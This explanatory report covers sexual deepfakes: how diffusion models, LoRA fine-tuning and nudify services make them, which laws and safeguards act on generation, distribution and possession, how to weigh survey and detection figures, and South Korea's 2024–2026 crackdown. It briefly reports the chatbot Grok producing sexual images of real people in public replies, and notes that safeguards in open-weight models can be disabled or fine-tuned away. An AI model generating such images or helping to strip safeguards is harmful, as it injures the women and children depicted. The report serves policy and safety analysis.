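# What national crackdowns on sexual deepfakes teach about safeguards for open-weight image models

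## How sexual deepfakes are made and where the law can intervene

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) without that person's consent. If the person is under 18, the image is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The practice came to public notice in 2017, when members of a Reddit forum were putting famous women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. It has since spread to schools and, through the chatbot Grok in late 2025, to public replies on a large social network. Governments have responded with criminal offences, removal duties for websites and bans on tools. South Korea began a national crackdown in August 2024 after a scandal over deepfakes traded in chat rooms. Nearly all US states now have some law on the subject, according to a tracker used in the survey *How to Stop Playing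 Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

### Whom the images target, and why a known fake still harms

Almost all the people in sexual deepfakes are women and girls. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that women make up about 99% of the people in pornographic deepfake videos online. The skew also appears where deepfake requests are mostly not sexual. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men in a market for paid requests on the model-sharing site Civitai. Only 24 of these deepfake requests were for sexual content.

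Sexual deepfakes used to target mostly celebrities. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from one anonymous message board over 41 days in early 2026. They classed 55.8% as showing people who were not public figures, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that increase reflects the choice of site, because an older site that was often studied allowed only celebrity targets. The software that sorted celebrities from others was also wrong about one time in eight. Still, requests on the message board for images of ordinary people outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one.

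The number of people this has happened to is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Flynn and colleagues found rates from 1.8% to 14.1% for adults, and rates of 6% and 36.3% in two surveys of young people. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. That figure is a projection from household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country.

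Sexual deepfakes can harm the people they depict even though the images are fake. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australians who had been targets and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to make or share such images. The targets described the same anxiety, shame and withdrawal that researchers had already found in people whose real intimate pictures were shared. They also had to prove that the pictures were false. One woman told her manager that an explicit account in her name was not hers, and he replied that he had assumed it was her side job. Another woman received the images from the man who had made them, who insisted that they showed her and that nobody would know otherwise.

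A warning label does not remove a deepfake's effect on viewers either. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) warned people that a video was a deepfake, then showed them a fictional official admitting to a bribe. These viewers rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group, whose video had background noise over the incriminating words, averaged −0.40. The videos were not sexual, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the fictional set-up may have shaped the answers.

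The main problem with sexual deepfakes may not be that viewers believe they are real. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that people blamed and judged women over content they knew to be fake. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) notes that many of the tools label their own output as fake, and that the images still cause harm. Rules that require makers to label AI content, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, therefore do little about this kind of abuse.

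### From face-swapping to a single photograph

The deepfakes of 2017 came from face-swapping software. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) explains that one part of such a program, the encoder, learns to compress a face into a short numerical description, and another, the decoder, learns to rebuild the face from it. The user trains a separate encoder-decoder pair on video of each of two people, then swaps the decoders so that one person's face appears with the other's expressions. This took a lot of footage of both people and a long training run. Many people could still make sexual deepfakes, since one undressing app of that period had more than 95,000 users, but the results were often crude.

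Diffusion models changed this in 2022. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description, until a picture is left. It learns to do this by being trained on a vast number of captioned images. The results of that training are stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image models released in 2022, one hosted and one open-weight. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted model, which users could reach only through the company's servers. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run privately and alter. Its training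 data included a good deal of sexual material, and users could switch off its content filter. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people, whereas altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for doing so. The models differed both in their training data and in how people accessed them, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered.

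Much of the alteration is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of images so that it can produce something new. Within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, a published technique let users teach a model one person's appearance from three to five photographs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small, easily shared file of extra weights that users load with the model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that about 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer are enough to make such a file. Of 2,000 model variants for depicting identifiable people that the study examined closely, 96% depicted women.

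Nudify services are websites, apps or chat bots that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. The user uploads one picture and gets the result within minutes, so making a sexual deepfake no longer takes any skill.

### The path of one image

Ding and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred reports, studies, laws and news articles and sorted the technologies behind this abuse into eleven kinds with five roles. The last column below adds who is in charge of each.

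| Role | Kinds of technology | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; interfaces (nudify services, chatbots) | Dataset compilers; model developers; operators of the site or app |
| Distribution | Distribution channels (social networks, dedicated sites, messaging apps) | Platform and site owners |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Group administrators and the platforms they use; search, advertising and app-store companies |
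| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, including model hosts; critical services (cloud hosting, domain names, sign-in) | Companies such as Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub; companies such as Amazon, Cloudflare and Google |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card and payment companies; cryptocurrency services |

A man who has only a colleague's profile photograph can make a fake nude of her with an image model trained on a dataset compiled years earlier. Many developers used LAION-5B, a dataset that listed about five billion captioned images from the web. Researchers later found links to CSAM among them. The dataset's compilers chose which images to list, and each model developer chose which to train on.

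The developer then publishes the weights on a model host, a website where people share models and add-on weights. Other people download the model, fine-tune it and upload the new version, sometimes repeatedly. The host can refuse or delete any of these files, but there are many to check. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants made to depict real people, though not all were made for sexual images.

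The next step is the nudify service, whose operator puts a model behind a simple web page and rents nearly everything else. An audit of 85 such sites, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62. The man finds the service through an advertisement or a search engine, as one perpetrator in the Australian interviews did, then pays by card and uploads the photograph. He posts the result in a chat room, where the room's administrator and the company behind the messaging app could each remove it. If it reaches an open website, a search engine may list it under the woman's name. Anyone who views the image may also save a copy that only they control.

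The link between open-weight models and nudify services is partly guesswork. These services seldom disclose which model they run, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced it. Kamachee and colleagues depict the services as running on modified open-weight models, which is plausible, but a safeguard in the next open-weight release will hinder the services only if they depend on such releases. The map also shows only where a measure could act, not how much abuse passes through each point.

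### Three levels at which a measure can act

Laws and safeguards can intervene when someone makes an image (generation), when someone shares or finds it (distribution), or when someone keeps or views it (possession).

A law aimed at generation can punish the person who makes the image, the supplier of the tool or the developer of the model. Texas has made it an offence for individuals to create sexual deepfakes, but exempts developers of publicly accessible AI software. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a nudification tool. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law that forbids the owners of websites and apps from letting users nudify pictures. Ding and colleagues read this law as not covering the models themselves.

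Laws in two other states show why wording matters to model developers. Tennessee's law covers software *designed* to create abusive material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator *used* to create such material if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose open-weight model, since nobody designed it for abuse, but the model's developer might well be liable in Arkansas. Technical safeguards, such as filtering training data or blocking requests, also work at the generation level, as does cutting off a nudify service's payments or advertising.

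Most law so far acts on distribution. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, prohibits sharing intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Britain's new Act also sets a 48-hour limit. Hash matching also acts on distribution. A platform stores a digital fingerprint of a known image and blocks copies of it. Ding and Suresh object that removal leaves the work to the victim, who has to find and report each picture while the tools keep producing new ones. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly address technology companies, and two of those, in California and New York, concern the removal or reporting of images already online.

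Possession measures apply at the end of the path. None of the eleven technologies corresponds to this level, because these measures deal with a person and what is on that person's devices. British courts can now order offenders to delete intimate images, and UNICEF wants every government to criminalize possession of AI-made CSAM. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a new offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison covers possessing an AI tool adapted to make CSAM. Although it concerns possession, that offence belongs with generation because it can apply before any image exists.

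### What changes once the weights are on a private computer

With a hosted model, every request passes through the owner's servers. The owner can refuse the request, record it, check the picture before the user sees it and close the user's account. If a safeguard fails, the owner can repair it for everyone at once or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer loses each of these powers over every downloaded copy.

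Someone who runs an image model on their own computer sends no requests to any company. A law against creating sexual deepfakes still applies to that person, but the police will usually learn of the offence only if the image is shared or leaked, or if they search the computer for some other reason. The operator of a nudify service, however, sees every request, and its whole business is fulfilling them.

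The same features also make open weights useful, because people can work in private, adapt a model to neglected languages and test it without asking the owner. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these benefits but warn that users can trivially disable any filter outside the model and, with enough fine-tuning, undo safeguards inside it. They think the realistic aim is to make those safeguards laborious enough to undo that people are deterred from trying.

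Developers can still learn about some misuse after releasing an open-weight model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that they monitor the altered versions people post publicly and look at abuse of similar hosted models for hints of what users do in private. These signals can reveal a new kind of misuse, but they cannot prevent someone from making a particular image, and developers cannot recall copies already on other people's machines. Developers therefore have to act before release to keep a model from producing particular kinds of images.

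## How to tell whether a measure reduced harm

A measure against sexual deepfakes works if fewer people become targets, or if fewer people see the images of those who do. Nobody can observe either number directly, because much of the abuse happens on private computers and in closed chat groups, and some targets never find out. Governments and researchers therefore rely on indirect figures, such as police reports or counts of images found online, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the amount of abuse.

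### Why reports can rise while abuse falls

Police reports can rise even when abuse falls, because the number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that victims report. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 incidents in the year before a crackdown, and victims report 10% of them, so the police receive 100 reports. The crackdown then deters some offenders, and the publicity persuades more victims to come forward. The next year incidents fall to 700, but victims report 30% of them, so the number of reports more than doubles to 210.

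Reports can also fall while incidents rise. If incidents had risen to 1,500 but victims had lost faith in the police and reported only 5% of them, the police would have received 75 reports, and the crackdown would have looked like a success.

Many victims don't report abuse, so we can only interpret a count of reports if we know roughly what share do. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, asked adults in ten countries whether anyone had taken, digitally altered, stolen or shared a sexual picture of them without permission, or threatened to share one. Of the victims, 38.8% had made a formal report and 30.9% had told nobody. A request to a website or search engine counted as a formal report, so the share who went to the police is probably much lower.

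Young people also overestimate how readily they would tell someone if they were targeted. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, found in *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes* that 62% of those who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had. Women interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* expected the police to blame them for putting photographs online, and most did not know which laws applied. A campaign that changed those beliefs would raise the number of reports even if the number of offences stayed the same.

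Other indicators have similar weaknesses.

| Indicator | What it counts | What can move it besides the amount of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Incidents that someone brings to the police | Publicity, trust in the police, new offences |
| Arrests | Suspects whom the police identify and detain | Staffing, priorities, search powers, old cases |
| Removal requests | Requests to take images down | Awareness of the service, repeat requests for copies |
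| Victim-centre intake | People who ask a support centre for help | Funding, new centres, publicity |
| Population surveys | People who say they have been targets | Wording, age group, targets who never find out |
| Site traffic | Visits to nudify services or deepfake sites | New web addresses, moves to chat apps, automated visits |
| Counts of generated images | Images that researchers or hotlines find | Where they look, how hard, and how they classify |

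Arrest counts mainly measure police work. Police were arresting nearly 1,000 offenders a month over online child sexual abuse, according to a senior officer at Britain's National Crime Agency quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed. The arrest figure covers all online abuse, not just AI images, and more officers would raise it even if offending fell.

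Removal requests reflect victims' experience more closely, but their number depends on how many victims know where to ask. The IWF and the charity Childline run a helpline for British under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The rise may mean that more children were targeted or that more had heard of the helpline. AI may not have produced all the images, since the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) also includes other digital manipulation.

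Site traffic measures demand only at the sites being tracked. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that found 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of fake nudes in September 2023. It also found 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services, with at least a million users. Blocking the websites would reduce the visitor count, but some of those visitors might join the Telegram groups instead.

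Direct counts of sexual deepfakes depend on how researchers classify the images. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), software flagged 2,643 conversations with the chatbot Grok as producing such images, but manual review confirmed only 1,526.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys can reach victims who told nobody. They are probably the best way to track changes in abuse, if researchers ask similar people the same question before and after a measure takes effect. So far researchers have rarely done this, and the existing results are hard to compare.

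*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) used the same ten-country survey, which the polling firm YouGov ran with 16,693 adults in May and June 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the paper's 2.2% figure for people who had images of them generated, but that figure also includes people whose deepfakes someone had shared or threatened to share. The figure for creation alone was 1.2%.

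Even that figure excludes still images, such as photographs put through a nudify service. YouGov first asked respondents whether anyone had made a digitally altered nude or sexual image of them. Those who said yes were then asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. When Umbach and colleagues counted all digitally altered images, the share rose to 8.0% among the same respondents.

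*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, in which 11.3% said someone had created a deepfake or digitally altered sexual image of them. This was three years before diffusion models became widely available. The difference between the 11.3% from 2019 and the 1.2% from 2023 does not show that abuse fell, because the two surveys measured different things.

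The period a survey covers also matters. The ten-country survey covered everything since the respondent turned 18, and a lifetime rate like this would barely fall for years even if all abuse stopped tomorrow. Umbach and colleagues conclude that specific laws do not deter enough, because people in countries with such laws still reported being victims. This is weak evidence, since some incidents may predate the laws and nobody knows what the rates would have been without them.

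Men were more likely than women to say that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%), although nearly all the deepfakes that researchers find online show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that women are less likely to discover images that men share among themselves. If so, surveys undercount the people whom a law against privately creating deepfakes is meant to protect.

The surveys that UNICEF ran with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT are better suited to tracking change, because their questions covered only the past year. In the worst-affected of the 11 countries, about one child in 25 said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes. But each country's survey included only about 1,000 children, so one in 25 is about 40. If a later survey found 28, chance alone could easily explain the 30% fall. A national survey would need several thousand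 children to detect a fall of that size reliably.

Thorn's figures have the same problem. In its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of American teenagers said they had been victims and 10% knew someone who had. The survey took place in October 2024 and, according to Thred's *Study reveals explicit deepfakes are rife among US teens*, included just over 700 people aged 13 to 17. In Thorn's *Youth Perspectives Survey 2025*, the figure for teenage victims was 4%. This is not good evidence of a fall, because the figures come from two different surveys and, with 700 respondents, the 6% could easily be off by nearly two percentage points in either direction. However, Thorn surveys 1,000 people aged 9 to 17 every year, according to its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), so the results could become a usable series if it keeps asking the same question.

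### How detection counts mislead

IWF analysts found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, an increase of more than 260-fold and probably the most dramatic in this field. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) put the rise at 26,362%, using a slightly earlier count.

Much of this increase is probably real, because video generators improved a great deal in that time. But the ratio is so large mostly because the starting number was tiny. If analysts had found 130 videos in 2024, the same total for 2025 would have been a 26-fold rise. IWF's *Number of AI videos of child sexual abuse increases sharply* (2025) compared 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025 with two in the same period of 2024, a 643-fold rise. The full-year ratio was lower, but the problem had not become less serious.

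The number of still images the IWF found fell by roughly a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose 260-fold. The IWF found 8,029 AI images and videos in total that year, 14% more than in 2024. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 still images for 2025, so the 2024 number must have been about 7,000. Someone who looked only at still images might have credited a new law or safeguard with the fall. But *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

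These swings may be due as much to changes in how analysts search as to changes in the abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that IWF analysts found over 20,000 suspected AI-made explicit images on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Only a minority were illegal under British law, but examining one more forum could add thousands of images to a year's total. The number of images also doesn't equal the number of children, because some creators make large sets showing the same child.

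The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, receives most of its reports from technology companies. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise in reports involving generative AI from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. These totals don't measure how many images people made, because NCMEC counts reports, and while some concern AI-made images, others concern grooming guides or nudify apps.

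Bulk reporting can distort such totals even more. A company that scans a training dataset for known CSAM and reports every match can add a very large number of "AI-related" reports at once, though the pictures may be old photographs that no AI model produced. Such scans are useful because they keep the material out of a model, but the resulting surge in reports would look like a surge in misuse. The totals for 2023 and 2024 do not separate training-data matches from generated images, so readers cannot tell from them how much these scans inflated the count. Anyone who uses NCMEC's figures to judge a law needs to know which companies sent the reports and what the reports contained.

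### Comparison and displacement

If a good indicator falls after a new law, the law may have reduced harm, but other changes around the same time could also explain the fall. The company behind a popular chatbot may have tightened its filters that month, or a scandal may have frightened offenders before the law took effect.

Comparison with a similar country helps to separate these causes. In another invented example, the share of teenagers targeted each year falls from 4% to 3% in a country with a new law, and from 4% to 3.5% in a similar country without one. If the two rates would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, the law accounts for half of the one-percentage-point fall. That assumption is more believable if the rates had moved together for several years before the law.

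It is hard to measure a law's effect on online abuse by comparing countries, because the same sites serve people in many countries. If an American law closes a site, Australian users lose access too, so Australia no longer shows what would have happened without the law.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, avoided this problem by making comparisons within websites. They studied two events a week apart, the US House of Representatives' vote for the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025 and the closure of one of the largest sexual deepfake sites, and followed three other sites until the end of September. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a comparison whose weekly activity had closely matched that of the deepfake section before the vote. This method, called synthetic control,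 estimates what would have happened without the two events.

Activity rose in the deepfake section of one forum, which gained 737 more posts a week than its comparison, and on a request board on another site, which gained 3,294. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes. On the third site, posts tagged as AI-generated increased, but posts tagged as fakes or celebrities showed no clear change.

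Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the abuse mostly moved elsewhere, but their figures suggest that displacement explains only part of the increase. The closed site had about 49,000 posts over its seven years, roughly 130 a week. Unless it had become far busier towards the end, its users could not account for 737 extra posts a week on one forum alone. Better AI tools may explain some of the growth, and they would not have increased posting in ordinary pornographic sections. The increase on that forum also began in mid-March, before the vote or the closure. So the study is good evidence against a large fall in deepfake activity on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that either event caused the rise.

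To check for displacement, researchers have to look at where users might go next. The closed site had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also point to 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking. Two large sex-advertising sites stopped operating, but within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visitors.

Displacement may offset only part of a measure's effect. If closing a site stops users from making 1,000 images a month there, but they make 600 of them with another tool, the net reduction is 400. A researcher who tracks only the closed site will overestimate the reduction as 1,000.

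### Four grades of evidence

The evidence that a measure reduced harm can be sorted into four grades.

| Grade | What the evidence contains | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fall against a comparison | Harm fell more than in a similar country or group without the measure, after a check for displacement | The measure probably reduced harm |
| Fall without a comparison | Harm fell after the measure, but nobody knows what would have happened otherwise | The measure may have reduced harm |
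| Enforcement activity only | Arrests, fines, removals or closed sites | Someone used the measure; its effect on harm is unknown |
| No measurement | No relevant figures | Nothing either way |

Evidence that harm fell should come from surveys that repeat the same question or from image counts that use the same search method each time. A drop in police reports is not enough, for the reasons given in the invented example. If a good comparison finds no fall, as in the study of the three sites, that counts against the measure.

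A laboratory test of a technical safeguard may show that a model can no longer produce sexual images, but it cannot show that fewer people become targets, because offenders may use an older model instead.

A measure may have worked and still get a low grade, because most of these laws are new and good surveys take time and money. Some measures also help individuals without changing the number of new deepfakes. For example, a woman is better off if a website takes down a fake picture of her before her colleagues find it.

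## South Korea's crackdown from 2024 and what its figures show

In August 2024, South Koreans learned that members of Telegram chat rooms were trading sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew. The government responded with police campaigns, new offences and more help for victims. Police recorded about a quarter fewer deepfake offences in 2026 than in 2025, but the number of deepfakes reaching the media regulator each month rose by about two-thirds.

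### From the chat rooms to the yearly campaigns

A case at Seoul National University drew attention in the first half of 2024, followed in August by a case at Inha University and then others among school pupils. Deepfakes had attracted little concern before then because most known targets were K-pop singers and other celebrities, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's and family foundation in Gyeonggi province. By 6 September 2024, the education ministry had received 434 reports from schools that year. The victims were 588 students, 27 teachers and two other staff.

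Until then, offenders had little reason to fear the police. In 2023, detectives suspended 38.2% of their investigations into faked sexual images, compared with 10.9% for digital sex crimes overall. According to 백 and 박, many victims did not report because they assumed the police would never find the culprit, and offenders were confident they would not be caught.

The police began a special campaign against sexual deepfakes on 28 August. The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* reports that it was planned to run for seven months, until 31 March 2025. In October, the National Assembly raised the penalties and made it a crime to possess or view a sexual deepfake, or to create one even without planning to share it. On 6 November, the government published a plan that combined these penalties with duties for platforms, faster help for victims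 and lessons in schools.

The Assembly also let police go undercover to investigate online sexual crimes against adults, which they could already do when the victims were minors. *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속* (채, 2026) reports that in December 2025, police in Busan got a court's permission to use false identities in a Telegram room where people shared sexual deepfakes. The investigation led them to a serving police officer in Seoul, whom they detained in September 2026 on suspicion of making fake nudes of an acquaintance and keeping about 5,600 illegal videos.

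The police also needed Telegram's help to identify the people behind its accounts. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (The Star) lists cooperation with Telegram among the methods they used in the year to October 2025, but it is unclear how much the company helped. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that the police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received responses to about 15,466, or 58%. These figures do not separate Telegram from the other companies, and a response does not necessarily identify a suspect.

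A Seoul police officer quoted by Jung wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty under which countries help each other obtain electronic evidence. In 2023, the Council of Europe invited South Korea to join. By November 2025, 81 countries had ratified the treaty, but South Korea had not.

A national support centre had helped victims of digital sex crimes since 2018. The October 2024 amendments gave it a firm legal basis. In April 2025 the government relaunched it as the head of a network with a single telephone number and local centres in all 17 provinces and large cities.

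On 1 November 2024, while the deepfake campaign was running, the police started a year-long campaign against all kinds of online sexual violence. A second broad campaign ran from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026.

Public attention had meanwhile moved on. The president declared martial law in December 2024, and his impeachment and a change of government followed. 백 and 박 complain that the special deepfake campaign ended in March 2025 without even a press release on its overall results.

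### A surge of reports that soon faded

Before the special campaign, the police received an average of 1.85 reports of sexual deepfakes a day. Between 28 August and 25 September 2024 they received 367, or 12.66 a day. Heavy news coverage of the scandal probably led many victims to report images that were already months old, and offenders are unlikely to have suddenly made seven times as many deepfakes. In a later education ministry survey, 97.2% of students had heard about the school cases.

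The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives a lower rate of 6.98 reports a day by November. This is an average over the campaign up to then, including its busy first month, so the rate in November itself must have been even lower.

We can estimate how much lower the rate was after 25 September. The article also reports a total of 649 cases since January, but at 6.98 a day, 649 reports would take 93 days, which is exactly the time from 28 August to 28 November. If all 649 came in during the campaign, only 282 arrived after 25 September. That is about 4.4 a day, roughly a third of the rate in the first month but still more than twice the rate before the campaign.

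This decline is weak evidence of deterrence. Each victim of an old deepfake needs to report it only once, so a backlog of old cases would produce a surge in reports and then a decline even if offenders carried on as before.

### Two yearly campaigns compared

The police published the results of each yearly campaign in mid-November. The figures below for the first campaign come from *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (Financial News, 2025), and those for the second come from *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026).

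| | Campaign ending October 2025 | Campaign ending October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 365 days | 349 days |
| Offences recorded | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| of which deepfakes and other faked sexual images | 1,553 (35%) | 1,168 (26%) |
| of which sexual material involving minors | 1,513 (34%) | 1,314 (29%) |
| of which illegal filming | 857 (19%) | 1,115 (25%) |
| of which other illegal sexual videos | 490 (11%) | 814 (18%) |
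| Cases solved | 3,411 | 3,267 |
| People arrested | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| People held in custody | 221 | 148 |

The police solved 4% fewer cases and arrested 4% fewer people in the second campaign, but it was 16 days shorter. In both campaigns they solved just over nine cases and arrested just under ten people a day, so the drop in the totals is not evidence of any change in crime. Most of the people they arrested were never held in custody.

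Arrests can also change quickly with police effort. *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거...10대 절반 차지* (박, 2026) reports 1,506 arrests in the first six months of the second campaign, or about 250 a month. That leaves 1,924 for the remaining five and a half months, or about 350 a month. *성착취물 유포·시청 등 1506명 검거…위장수사 246% 늘었다* (장, 2026) reports that undercover work had increased 246% by June, and the police opened 879 undercover investigations over the whole campaign.

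One investigation can add many arrests to a campaign's total. In a case described by 김, a man in his twenties offered on social media to make sexual deepfakes of people's acquaintances, and he sold them from 2023 until February 2026. The police arrested him and 112 customers, all of them men. Those 113 arrests count towards the second campaign, although some of the purchases may have been three years old.

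Recorded deepfake offences fell by 25% from one campaign to the next, or by 21% per day if the second count covers only the 349 days of the campaign. The police also compared January to October of each year, which gives periods of equal length, and found a 27% fall, from 1,603 offences to 1,176. They credit tougher punishment and the government's wider response.

The total number of offences hardly changed because other kinds increased. Illegal filming rose by 30% and other illegal sexual videos by 66%. These increases make it less likely that deepfake offences fell because people were less willing to report online sexual crimes in general. They don't rule out a loss of interest in deepfakes in particular, or a change in how officers classify cases.

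### Why the official counts disagree

Published figures for deepfake offences in the first yearly campaign include both 1,553 and 1,827. Financial News explains that the smaller number covers only the offence of making or sharing faked sexual images under the main sexual violence law, while the larger one adds deepfakes of minors that the police recorded as child sexual exploitation material. The added group must therefore contain 274 offences.

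The Korea Herald reported instead that the police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories, but that does not fit the figures. If the 1,553 had already included those 274 offences, adding them could not have raised the total to 1,827.

The later figures are also inconsistent. The police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, but only 1,168 in the whole twelve-month campaign, which began the previous November. A year earlier, they recorded 1,603 offences in ten months and 1,553 in twelve. Ten months cannot contain more offences than the twelve months that include them, so the police must have used two definitions. The January-to-October counts probably include deepfakes of minors. Offences fell by about a quarter under either definition.

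The sources differ more on 2024. 백 and 박 cite police crime statistics showing 550 recorded offences, up from 168 in 2023. 이데일리's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) gives 565, up from 32 in 2020. The difference of 15 hardly matters and may come from a later revision or a slightly different list of crimes.

The number of reports to the police was much higher, at 964 for 2024. Reports and recorded offences are different counts, and neither is simply part of the other. In 2021, for example, the police recorded 259 offences but only 156 reports. The 964 reports probably do not cover the full year. At 1.85 reports a day, the police would have received about 440 before the campaign began, and another 649 by 28 November would bring the total to nearly 1,100.

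These series are not directly comparable, and mixing them can produce opposite trends. The 1,168 offences in the latest campaign are 21% more than the 964 reports in 2024 but 36% fewer than the 1,827 offences in the first campaign.

The definition of the crime also changed. For most of 2024, the old law applied, which required proof that the person meant to share the images. The police said the broader law was one reason for the rise the following year, along with better AI tools. Some of the 1,553 offences would not have been crimes a year earlier. In the first campaign, police may also have caught many people who already had sexual deepfakes when possession became illegal, which would make the next year look better by comparison.

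Not all of these offences involve AI, because the Korean law covers any faked sexual image of a real person, including a crude edit. 백 and 박 summarise a study of 124 court judgments in which clumsy fakes were more common than convincing ones. In another study, of 152 judgments, offenders used a phone app in 13.8% of cases, photo-editing software in 8.8% and a Telegram bot in 1.3%. In 22.6% they asked someone else to make the image. The studies did not identify the models behind the apps and bots, so they do not show how many offenders relied on open-weight models. Many of the cases probably predate the best current image generators.

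### The regulator's count went the other way

The Korea Communications Standards Commission reviews illegal material online and can ask websites to remove it. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the number of sexual deepfakes the commission received for review. The last column shows monthly averages so that 2026 can be compared with earlier years.

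| Period | Deepfakes sent for review | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 | 159 |
| 2022 | 3,574 | 298 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | 2,172 |

The number fell by 32% in 2025, the first full year after the new laws, but in the first eight months of 2026 the monthly average was 65% higher than in 2025 and 13% higher than in 2024. At that rate the total for 2026 would be about 26,000, the highest so far. A report written at the end of 2025, before this rise, could have presented the fall as a success. The Korea Herald gives an increase of only 9.9% for 2026 because it compares eight months of that year with all twelve of 2025.

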